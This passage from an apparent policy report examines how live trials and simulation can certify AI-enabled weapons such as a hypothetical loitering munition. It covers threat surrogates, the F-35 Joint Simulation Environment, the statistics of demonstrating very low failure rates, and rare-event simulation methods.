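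Some of the extra cost may come from rules that test organisations wrote for crewed aircraft and ships. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, recommends broadening test safety policies to reflect the particular risks of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because their failures may still be costly or disrupt operations but pose a different risk to human life than failures of crewed systems. When an uncrewed aircraft crashes on an empty range, the programme loses an aircraft but no pilot. Rules that reflected this difference would allow more live trials and so weaken the case for replacing them with simulation. CNAS also wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools.

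The proposal is sensible where the range is empty. But the drone that hit the Chancellorsville also had no crew, and it injured two sailors on the ship. Safety rules for uncrewed weapons should therefore depend on who is within reach if the weapon or its controls fail, and learned software makes it harder to predict who that will be. Rules can be looser for a small drone with little fuel over a remote desert than for a fast armed boat near a shipping lane.

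Testers can remove most of the danger from testing the munition without giving up live evidence. They can fly its camera and targeting software over real traffic on an unarmed aircraft and record which vehicles the munition would have attacked. They can also send the complete munition, with an inert warhead, towards an empty, remote-controlled ambulance. Neither test includes both real people and an attack.

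Neither test covers the final dive with people moving nearby. That dive is too dangerous to test live, so testers also cannot collect live data to validate a simulation of it. They would have to extrapolate from the two safer tests, much as the United States certifies nuclear weapons without explosive tests. An official could accept simulated evidence for those last seconds, with a wide allowance for error, and still require live evidence for everything before them.

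## The shortage of realistic enemy stand-ins

A programme that can afford live trials and has a safe place to hold them still needs a realistic enemy to test against. Testers can rarely get an enemy's newest equipment, so they use threat surrogates, physical stand-ins such as target drones, radar emulators and jammers. Where no good surrogate exists, a simulated enemy may look like the only option. How much the simulated results should count towards certification depends on why there is no good surrogate.

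### What testers lack

A threat surrogate has to resemble the enemy system in whatever ways affect the weapon under test. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* for fiscal 2025, its latest yearly list of shortages, calls for surrogates of realistic size, number and capability. For ground targets, DOT&E wants ranges to have enough movable vehicle shells, with the coatings, camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use.

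Such details can matter more to learned software than to a human gunner. Suppose a range uses mock-ups of an enemy missile launcher that have the right outline but no warm engine. A gunner would probably still recognise them. If the loitering munition's software has learned to rely on engine heat, it may miss the mock-ups but hit real launchers, so the trial would understate its hit rate. If its developers trained it on pictures of the same mock-ups, the trial could overstate the hit rate.

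The lists change slowly. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* listed a need for stand-ins for multi-stage anti-ship missiles, modern jammers, enemy submarines and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. All four were still on the list two years later. The table draws on that latest list and on the fiscal 2024 edition, which is more detailed.

| Enemy system | What testers have | What is missing |
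|---|---|---|
| Supersonic anti-ship missile | The GQM-163 target drone | Evasive manoeuvres, the steepest dives and longer flights |
| Missile that changes from subsonic to supersonic flight | No suitable target | The whole flight profile |
| Jammers of radar, GPS and data links | Some emitters | Enough of them, and enough kinds, for a realistic signal environment |
| Diesel-electric submarine | No accurate mobile target | Its small size, its sound and its ability to rest on the sea floor |
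| Torpedo countermeasures | American devices | The different way in which foreign devices work |
| Hypersonic missile | A first target, flown in fiscal 2025 | The full range of speeds and manoeuvres |
| Swarms of uncrewed aircraft and boats | No accredited surrogate for tests of shipboard lasers | A swarm that testers can safely fire at |

Most radar emulators on American ranges and in laboratories copy only the signals that an enemy radar sends out. They leave out the processing behind the signals, including the logic that helps a modern radar resist jamming. A team can use such an emulator to learn whether an aircraft detects the radar, but not whether jamming would make the real radar lose its target.

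DOT&E gives few figures for these shortages, but it has counted its most advanced radar emulators, which testers can reprogram and move between ranges. Its *FY19 DOD Programs* listed 16, of which nine were to stay in Nevada, five in California and two in Florida. Neither the Nevada nor the California group would be big enough by itself for some future tests of the F-35 fighter.

The same lists show that many digital stand-ins are missing too, which weakens the case for turning to simulation. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated. The Navy had no models of the foreign radars that provide targeting data for anti-ship missiles, so DOT&E could not assess how well ships' systems would work against those radars. DOT&E adds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can develop validated,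 detailed models of them.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 is the best-documented case of simulated trials counting as test evidence because real ranges lacked the necessary threats. Before the Pentagon could approve full-rate production, testers had to show how the fighter would perform against dense, layered defences that included the latest enemy systems. The open-air ranges did not have those systems, so DOT&E required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator at Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland. The F-35s defended against enemy aircraft in 11 trials and against cruise missiles in 22. The other 31 were combined attack missions, in which they fought enemy aircraft, struck ground targets and destroyed air defences.

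Human pilots sit in the simulator's cockpits. A model called F-35 In-A-Box runs the aircraft's real software on commercial workstations, while other models supply the terrain, the weapons and the enemy. Running the real software avoids the fault that DOT&E found in the Navy's Aegis simulation, which modelled the specification rather than the code.

The simulator was years late. In 2015 the programme office took over the project from the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, and expected to finish it in 2017. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2021, the new government team underestimated how much work it would take to integrate and accredit such a complex simulation, and the finish date slipped by nearly a year every year for six years. Outside experts concluded in May 2021 that the project needed more money and staff.

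Much of the work was validation, in which the team compared the simulation with F-35 flight data, first component by component and then as a whole, to check that the models interacted correctly. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2022 reports that by October of that year 74% of the component packages looked likely to pass, and that checks on the whole system were still under way. Three years earlier, DOT&E had warned that the simulation could mislead the officials and pilots who relied on it if it wasn't validated with open-air data.

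An executive committee accredited the simulation "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal 2023 records that the simulation still had 65 deficiencies against its requirements. DOT&E examined the workarounds and judged that the testing would be adequate. The last trial took place on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the Air Force's operational test agency. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

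By then the decision had little practical effect. Breaking Defense's *F-35 program completes key combat simulations, could pave way for full-rate production* (2023) reports that more than 900 F-35s already existed when the trials ended. If the simulated trials had revealed a design flaw, many of those aircraft would probably have needed refitting. A programme whose approval depends on a simulator needs to finish the simulator before it buys most of the weapons.

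DOT&E's director at the time, Schmidt (2024), told a congressional subcommittee that the evaluation also included 89 open-air mission trials and 75 live weapon events. Simulation supplied 64 of the 153 mission trials, or 42%. The programme earned this large certification credit by using the aircraft's real code, comparing the simulator with flight data over several years, and running live trials of the missions that the ranges could support. In DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report*, the director wrote that the simulator had "enabled adequate testing of the F-35".

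Testers needed the F-35 simulator mainly for threats that were not on the ranges, so they had no flights to compare with the simulation of those threats. That part of the simulation had to be based largely on intelligence about the enemy. Testers could still use flight data to check whether the simulated F-35 flew and sensed like a real one, and whether simulated versions of the threats on the ranges behaved like the range equipment.

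Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered, because the full test report is classified. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy, but the redactions hide the overall conclusions, according to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*.

The F-35 programme had a separate plan to test new software with fewer flights and rely more on Lockheed Martin's laboratories and simulations. DOT&E found in fiscal 2021 that this plan had not succeeded, because those facilities could not reproduce realistic flight conditions or the complexity and density of real targets. A better simulation might have replaced some of the flights, but DOT&E had pointed out in fiscal 2019 that the programme was planning to depend more on simulation without having significantly changed its facilities or fully funded the work.

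The F-35 case provides little evidence about learned autonomy, because human pilots flew all 64 trials. A pilot who notices that simulated missiles always turn the same way can treat it as a quirk of the simulator. A learned program that trains against the same missiles may build its tactics around the quirk and then fail against real ones. To trust simulated trials of such a program as much as trials with pilots, testers would also have to validate simulator details that pilots can safely ignore.

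Learned software may also change too often for this kind of validation. The 2023 accreditation covered one version of the aircraft's software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers fiscal 2025, gives early fiscal 2027 as the planned date for accrediting the simulator with the next version, more than three years after the first accreditation. A licensing dispute with Lockheed Martin over F-35 In-A-Box, which the F-35 Joint Program Office (2024) announced it had settled, contributed to the delay. DOT&E also called it unacceptable that the programme had contracted for only one more delivery of the aircraft model after the release due in 2026. If developers retrained a munition every few months, it would be several versions ahead of any simulator that took so long to accredit.

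### Missile defence

Missile defence has similar shortages, but no equivalent of the F-35's simulator. In 2018 the Missile Defense Agency began work on a detailed simulation of the whole defence, from the first sensor to the last interceptor. The agency stopped funding it in fiscal 2024, and early the next year DOT&E issued the warning Sherman reported about gaps in simulation tools. In its review of fiscal 2024, DOT&E described the existing simulations as "not adequate to conduct operational assessments".

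Testers cannot simply join up the models they already have. DOT&E, quoted in Defense Daily, said that limitations that are minor in a model of one element can "combine to create substantial impediments" when testers assess the whole system. Suppose an interception needs four independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and each model overstates that chance as 95%. The joined models would predict success in 81% of attacks, while the real defence would succeed in only 66%.

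In November 2023, the Army assessed a new air-defence radar with a three-day simulated battle that connected real equipment to models nobody had accredited. DOT&E ruled that the assessment was not adequate to judge the radar's performance, because it was uncertain whether the results represented reality.

More money could restart the simulation of the whole defence, but the agency would still need accurate models of enemy missiles to put into it. DOT&E has reported since fiscal 2021 that adversaries are developing missiles faster than testers can develop targets or detailed threat models. The models also have to include enemy jamming, decoys and raids of realistic size. Testers have made some progress with physical targets. DOT&E reports that in March 2025 the agency and the Navy tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target and simulated an engagement against it.

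### Lack of money and lack of knowledge

A test team may lack a stand-in for an enemy system because it cannot afford one or because nobody knows enough about the system to build one. The amount of certification credit given to simulation should differ between these two cases.

Suppose an army has captured an enemy launcher and measured it thoroughly. It wants 40 copies for a realistic test range but can afford only two. Digital copies can reasonably fill the gap, because engineers can check them against the captured launcher, and testers can compare the munition's simulated attacks with live runs on the two physical copies. If the results agree, an official has good grounds to give the simulated launchers substantial credit.

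Secrecy and regulation can limit outdoor testing much as a lack of money does. DOT&E gives security as one reason for moving some tests into the Joint Simulation Environment, and American aviation rules sometimes prevent testers from jamming GPS on several ranges at once. In these cases testers may understand the equipment well but be unable to switch it on outdoors. They can often collect validation data in a shielded chamber instead.

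If nobody on the army's side has examined the launcher and analysts have only photographs, digital and physical copies will both contain guesses about everything the photographs do not show. This kind of scarcity limits how much either kind of test can establish about the enemy's behaviour, so it is no reason to prefer live trials for that purpose. A live run against a physical copy would still provide real evidence about the munition's own camera, engine and flight.

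Many of the shortages on DOT&E's lists probably have both causes. The lack of an accurate submarine target seems to be mainly a matter of money, since several allied navies operate diesel-electric submarines and their general characteristics are known. Enemy radars are harder to classify, because engineers can record a radar's signals from far away but can study its internal processing directly only if they have one to take apart.

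### How a tester can tell which applies

The people who build the threat models hold much of the evidence. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a joint team from DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency that oversees this work. The team draws on intelligence reports and on foreign equipment that the United States has acquired and examined. It also oversees assessments of how much each physical or digital surrogate may differ from the real system. In fiscal 2025 it completed 20 models of radio-frequency and infrared or optical threats, and more than 50 that can respond to electronic warfare during an engagement. Some of the missing knowledge about radar processing can therefore be obtained.

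A tester can ask whether engineers measured each important number in a threat model on a real example, inferred it from signals, or guessed it. The tester can also ask for a full specification of the physical surrogate and a price for building it. If engineers can supply both, the obstacle is money, but if they have to leave parts of the specification blank, the obstacle is at least partly a lack of knowledge.

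Past errors can also help testers estimate how inaccurate a new model might be. When an intelligence agency acquires foreign equipment, it can compare the equipment with the models analysts built beforehand. If earlier models of similar radars misjudged the detection range by 30%, a tester should expect errors of about that size in the next one. Another check is to have two teams build models separately from the same intelligence. Large differences between the models mean that the intelligence leaves much about the equipment uncertain. Close agreement is less informative, because both teams may have made the same wrong assumption.

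The tester then has to find out whether the missing knowledge affects the result. Suppose the analysts with the photographs estimate that the launcher's engine cover is between 5 and 25 degrees warmer than its surroundings. The munition must hit at least 80% of valid targets, and simulated runs give these invented results:

| Assumed extra warmth | Simulated hit rate |
|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 61% |
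| 15 degrees | 84% |
| 25 degrees | 92% |

A million simulated runs at 15 degrees would put the hit rate at 84%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the munition would appear to pass. But whether it meets the requirement depends on a temperature that nobody has measured. The official should give no credit for simulated runs against this launcher until somebody measures it. If the hit rate had stayed above 80% across the whole temperature range, the official could have credited the runs toward this requirement without that measurement.

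Simulation suits this exercise much better than live testing, because changing a number in a model is far cheaper than rebuilding a fleet of mock-ups. DOT&E similarly recommends that the missile defence agency keep investigating "parametric targets" so that testers can explore possible variations in a threat quickly and methodically.

The method covers only the unknowns that analysts have listed. Varying the engine temperature will not reveal the problem if the enemy also protects its launchers with heated decoys that no analyst has heard of, or changes its tactics after certification. When analysts cannot give even a plausible range for an unknown, testers have no sound input for the simulation, and the official must exclude that threat from the certified use or wait for better intelligence.

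## Why live runs cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

Even with cheap live runs, a safe range and perfect copies of the enemy's equipment, a programme would need tens of thousands or millions of runs to demonstrate a very low failure probability. That number follows from arithmetic, so a bigger budget or a better range does little to reduce it.

### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the failure probability, the chance that one run ends in a defined failure. One run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below p, testers choose n so that a weapon with failure probability p would get through every run only 5% of the time:

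(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Solving for n gives the size of the zero-failure test:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p.

A test can also allow one failure, but it then has to be longer. Testers need the n at which a weapon with failure probability p would fail no more than once only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

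Allowing one failure raises the number of runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p from about 3/p to about 4.7/p. Testers should choose how many failures to allow before they start, because extending a test only after a failure gives an unreliable weapon a second chance to pass.

| Failure probability to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
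|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,743,863 |

A perfect record can therefore be weak evidence of reliability. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but justify very different levels of trust. By the formula, 10 safe landings show only that the failure probability is below about 26%, while 200 show that it is below 1.5%.

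### The munition's two requirements

Fourteen straight hits, costing $2.8 million, are enough to support the claim that the hypothetical loitering munition hits at least 80% of valid targets. But such a short test would often reject a good weapon. A munition that hits 90% of the time has only a 23% chance of 14 hits in a row. With 100 runs, testers can allow up to 13 misses and still support the same claim, and the same munition would pass about 88% of the time.

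To show that a munition attacks forbidden objects in no more than 1 in 10,000 engagements, testers need 29,956 runs without such an attack. At $200,000 each, the runs would cost about $6 billion, and at ten a day they would take more than eight years. Even a munition ten times better than required would have a 26% chance of failing this test. If testers allowed one attack on a forbidden object, they would need 47,437 runs, which would cost $9.5 billion.

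Accepting less confidence does not make live testing practical. Even 50% confidence, which few officials would accept for a weapon, requires 6,932 clean runs and costs $1.4 billion. A $20 million budget buys 100 live runs. If all were clean, they would show with 95% confidence only that the munition attacks forbidden objects in fewer than 3% of engagements, which is almost 300 times the limit.

### Aircraft software and driverless cars

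Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before they used learned software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run an average of about 10 billion hours between failures, so observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

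The two NASA researchers also asked whether developers could shorten testing by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. Using failure data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input, if testers can process inputs faster than they arrive in use. For example, if a system receives one input a month and testers can process one in a tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. Engagements are also rare in a munition's life, and a fast simulator could run one in far less time than a live trial. However, Butler and Finelli doubted that real-time systems could often benefit from this exception.

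Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a tester who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing.

Data from a command and control system show diminishing returns from finding and fixing faults. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later fixes take longer to reach and improve the system less.

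In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to readers' claims that they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing. They accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but said other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software sets up the trials properly and recognises every failure.

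Kalra and Paddock (2016) make the best-known version of the argument, about driverless cars, in *Driving to Safety*. Their benchmark was the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

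If the cars do sometimes kill people, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that their death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. But testing the same fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate in two months if it injured no one, and the human crash rate in one month if it had no crashes. Deaths are harder to test for because they are rarer, so live runs can be practical for testing the cars' crash and injury rates but not their death rate.

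Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need to supplement test driving with other methods. They listed simulation as one of several candidates, but warned that even using all of them, it may be impossible to establish the cars' safety before the public uses them.

Derek Jones, who writes on software engineering, called the estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years silly, because 100,000 cars driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that a fleet of that size is already in mass use, whereas the calculation concerns the decision to allow such use. The same reply applies to weapons, because an army that collected the missing evidence by firing 30,000 munitions in a war would already have fielded the weapon without that evidence.

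### Military failure limits

Armed forces already set failure limits too low to confirm by direct testing. For systems that contain explosives and other energetic materials, the Pentagon typically requires the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a million or one in 10 million. This example comes from *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. By the zero-failure formula, a direct test of these limits would need about 3 million or 30 million trials without a failure.

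Engineers instead establish these limits on failure rates by analysis. For example, they can work through the ways a charge might go off too early, estimate the chance of each from tests of the parts, and divide the requirement among independent safeguards. More generally, Sparrow and colleagues describe a documented argument for safety that draws on all the available evidence.

The munition's invented limit of 1 in 10,000 is at least 100 times looser than these. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) cite the same threshold for robots that handle items. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software called on to act in an emergency. They observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements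 than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy requires advanced technology, which conflicts with the simple designs needed to protect against a system's own faults.

The practice with explosives shows that officials can reasonably accept a very low failure rate without testing it directly. That practice is a weaker precedent for learned software. An engineer can explain why a mechanical lock holds and can test the lock separately. According to Sparrow and colleagues, complex autonomous software has too many possible combinations of inputs and internal states for anyone to list. Analysts therefore cannot easily produce the same kind of evidence for how the munition selects targets.

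### What the formula assumes

The formula is valid only if the runs are independent, the test conditions follow the operational profile, and the software stays the same. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, accept that such assumptions may not hold for autonomous cars but consider the resulting models a useful approximation. All three assumptions are hard to meet for weapons that rely on machine learning.

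The operational profile is the hardest to supply. Sparrow and colleagues warn that testers probably won't know the right distribution of conditions for an autonomous system, even without an enemy. Suppose the munition attacks a forbidden object once in 100,000 engagements in clear daylight and once in 500 in haze at dusk. If 1% of engagements take place in haze at dusk, the overall rate is about 1 in 33,000, well within the limit. If the war moves to a place where 20% do, the same munition's rate rises to about 1 in 2,500, four times the limit. An enemy who discovers the weakness can also choose to fight at dusk.

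It is hard to treat failures as independent because every copy of the munition runs the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same moment across a whole force. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that can affect many vehicles together, including leap seconds, blizzards, holiday costumes and coordinated cyberattacks. In one such case, six F-22s lost their navigation together at the international date line.

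A zero-failure test that looks long enough can still miss a fault that affects many munitions at once. Suppose testers complete 30,000 runs by launching 300 groups of 100 munitions, and one group launch in 10,000 meets a condition that makes all 100 munitions attack a forbidden object. The average failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the testers have sampled the dangerous condition only 300 times, so their chance of seeing no failure is 97%, rather than the 5% given by the formula. In war, the same fault would cause 100 wrongful attacks at once.

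The same problem affects cheap surrogate flights. Suppose a small aircraft carries the munition's camera and software past 50 vehicles that it must not attack, at $5,000 a flight. If all 50 encounters count as independent runs, 600 flights costing $3 million would satisfy the formula. If the software's mistakes depend entirely on the day's light and weather, each flight counts as only one run, and the formula requires 30,000 flights costing $150 million. The true cost is probably between these figures, and testers would have to vary the conditions widely to find out where. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles dependence between successive runs by treating the chance of a second failure straight after a first as another unknown.

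Adding up clean live runs assumes that the software stays the same, but retraining changes it. A developer who retrains the munition after a failure may remove that fault and introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Without evidence that the old results still apply, testers must restart the count of clean runs from zero. If testers manage ten live runs a day and developers retrain every six months, each version gets about 1,800 runs. Even if none of those runs failed, they would show only that the failure probability is below about 1 in 600.

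At $1 a simulated run, testers could repeat all 29,956 runs after every retraining for about $30,000 and change the weather each time. They would still need an operational profile, because if they don't know how often the munition will meet haze at dusk, they will simulate it at the same wrong frequency they use on the range.

### Requirements that live runs can settle

Most requirements for a weapon are far less demanding than the limit on forbidden objects. If the munition must launch successfully 95% of the time, 59 launches without a failure are enough. If it must obey an order to abort 99% of the time, 299 trials without a failure are enough. One run can often test several requirements, so a programme of 300 live runs, costing $60 million, could demonstrate the required hit rate, launch rate and perhaps response to an abort order. The rarity of failures is no reason to replace live runs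 with simulated ones for these requirements. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

A series of live runs too short to demonstrate a very low failure rate can still reveal a high one. If the munition attacked forbidden objects in 1 engagement in 50, a series of 100 live runs would have an 87% chance of revealing it. An official who skipped those runs because they could never show that the munition met the 1-in-10,000 limit would lose a good chance of catching a serious fault, including one that the simulator had missed.

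Even the forbidden-object requirement may need fewer runs than 29,956. The munition can attack an ambulance only if one is present. If analysts know that forbidden objects appear in 1 engagement in 100, testers can place one in every run and need to show only that the munition attacks it less than 1% of the time. That takes 299 clean runs and about $60 million. Zhao and colleagues note that tests of selected scenarios can support an estimate of the overall failure rate if testers account for how often each scenario occurs.

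The saving in runs is only as reliable as the estimate of how often forbidden objects appear. If they really appear in 1 engagement in 10, the same 299 runs support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. Over a town, where ambulances, buses and schools may be in view almost all the time, this approach would save few runs. Testers would also have to vary the objects and their surroundings as they vary in real use. The approach suits a weapon restricted to open desert or sea much better than one meant for cities.

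The argument from rare failures holds for the munition over a town, where officials need evidence beyond live runs, but that evidence need not come from simulation. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) reviewed proposals for reducing the real-world driving needed to validate driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

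### How much prior evidence can save

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything testers knew before the first run, which in practice includes design reviews, component tests and perhaps the record of similar weapons. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate seems before the test, then updates those probabilities with the results. But few assessors can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on those probabilities when a test produces no failures.

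Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is no higher than 1 in 100,000". The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities fits that statement and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

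Let θ be the assessor's starting confidence that the failure probability is no higher than an ambitious target ε, and let p be the higher limit that the weapon has to meet. In the worst case, the assessor's belief is concentrated at two points, the target itself and a value just above the limit. After n clean runs, the confidence that the weapon meets the limit is then at least:

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

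For the munition, p is 1 in 10,000. If ε is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, reaching 95% confidence takes these numbers of clean runs:

| Starting confidence in the target | Clean live runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32,715 | $6.5 billion |
| 80% | 17,312 | $3.5 billion |
| 90% | 8,302 | $1.7 billion |
| 94% | 2,144 | $430 million |

The 95% means something different in each method. In the zero-failure test, it means that a weapon whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time. Here, it means that the assessor, after seeing the results, believes there is at least a 95% chance that the weapon meets the limit. The comparison is still useful because officials use both figures to make the same decision. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the weapon meets the limit needs 72% fewer runs than the zero-failure test requires, but no programme would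 pay for the remaining 8,302.

A single failure can cancel the reduction in required runs. Suppose the assessor who starts at 90% also assumes that no munition could have a failure probability below one in a million. One attack on a forbidden object would then raise the requirement from 8,302 runs to about 54,000, more than the ordinary test that allows one failure requires. The increase is this large because the worst case now includes the possibility that good munitions almost never fail, so one failure is strong evidence that the munition is bad.

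Testers also have to record the type of each failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. For the munition, a log should distinguish a failure to attack a valid target from an attack on a forbidden object.

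An assessor can use conservative Bayesian inference to carry some confidence from one software version to the next, if they can justify a belief about how retraining changed the failure rate. But that belief also needs evidence. According to Strigini, confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on the confidence an assessor could justify beforehand.

According to the formula, an assessor who wants to be 95% confident after 100 live runs of the munition without a failure must start with 94.96% confidence. The runs cost $20 million and add only 0.04 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting confidence could come from simulations, among other sources. If most of it comes from simulations, an official who counts the live runs only as passes and failures is certifying the weapon almost entirely by simulation.

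## How simulation estimates rare failures

At $1 a run, a programme can simulate far more engagements than it could fly. Counting the failures among randomly chosen runs works well if each run is quick and the failure is not too rare. For slower software or stricter limits on the failure rate, engineers use rare-event simulation, a family of sampling methods that estimate very small probabilities from far fewer runs. These methods can be very accurate if they sample every important kind of failure, but missing one can make the estimate much too low without any sign of the error in the results.

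### Plain random sampling

In plain random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw N engagements at random from the operational profile, simulate them all and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is p, the typical relative error of the result is approximately as follows, according to Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*:

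relative error ≈ 1 / √(Np)

If each simulated run fails with probability p, testers should expect about Np failures in N runs. The accuracy of their estimate of p depends on how many failures they see. About 100 failures give a relative standard error of 10%. If p is one in a million, seeing that many takes about 100 million runs.

The hypothetical loitering munition has a looser limit of 1 attack on a forbidden object per 10,000 engagements. A million simulated runs would cost $1 million and estimate a rate near that limit to within about 10%, so testers would hardly need a more sophisticated method.

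Running enough simulations is harder when the simulator is slow. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulated motorway scene where another vehicle cuts in front of it. The 2,000 plain runs took 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each, and produced no collision. By the zero-failure formula, this shows only that the truck would crash in fewer than 1 in 670 such encounters. At the same speed, 100 million runs would take 150 years on one computer. The computing would cost only about $1.6 million at the cloud price quoted in the paper, the price of eight live runs of the munition, but a programme would need hundreds of machines to finish within months.

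Plain sampling has one great advantage over the methods below, which is that testers don't need to know anything about where the failures lie.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. They first choose a new set of frequencies that favours the dangerous conditions and draw their runs from it. They then give each run a weight, which is the true probability of its conditions divided by the probability with which they sampled them. Finally they add up the weights of the runs that failed and divide by the total number of runs:

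estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), with w(x) = π(x) / q(x)

Here xᵢ stands for the conditions of run i, π(x) is the probability of conditions x in the operational profile, q(x) is the probability with which testers sampled them, and f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the munition attacks a forbidden object in 1 of every 500 engagements in haze at dusk and never in other conditions. One percent of engagements happen in haze at dusk, so the true rate is 1 in 50,000. Testers run 100,000 simulations and set half of them in haze at dusk.

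| | Haze at dusk | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real engagements | 1% | 99% |
| Share of simulated runs | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected attacks on forbidden objects | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of their weights | 2 | 0 |

Dividing the weighted total of 2 failures by 100,000 runs gives the correct failure rate, 1 in 50,000. An unweighted count would have given 1 in 1,000. With about 100 failures observed, the error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need 5 million runs to be as accurate.

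The testers in this example already knew that haze at dusk was dangerous, but in practice most of the work is finding good sampling frequencies. The ideal frequencies would produce only failures, in their true proportions, and would give the exact probability of failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that nobody can construct them, because doing so requires the probability that testers are trying to estimate.

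Engineers therefore approach the ideal in steps. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of simulations, shift the sampling towards the conditions that caused trouble, and repeat. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's use on systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision. If the chance of a near miss in an encounter is one in a billion, plain sampling would take billions of simulated encounters to estimate it.

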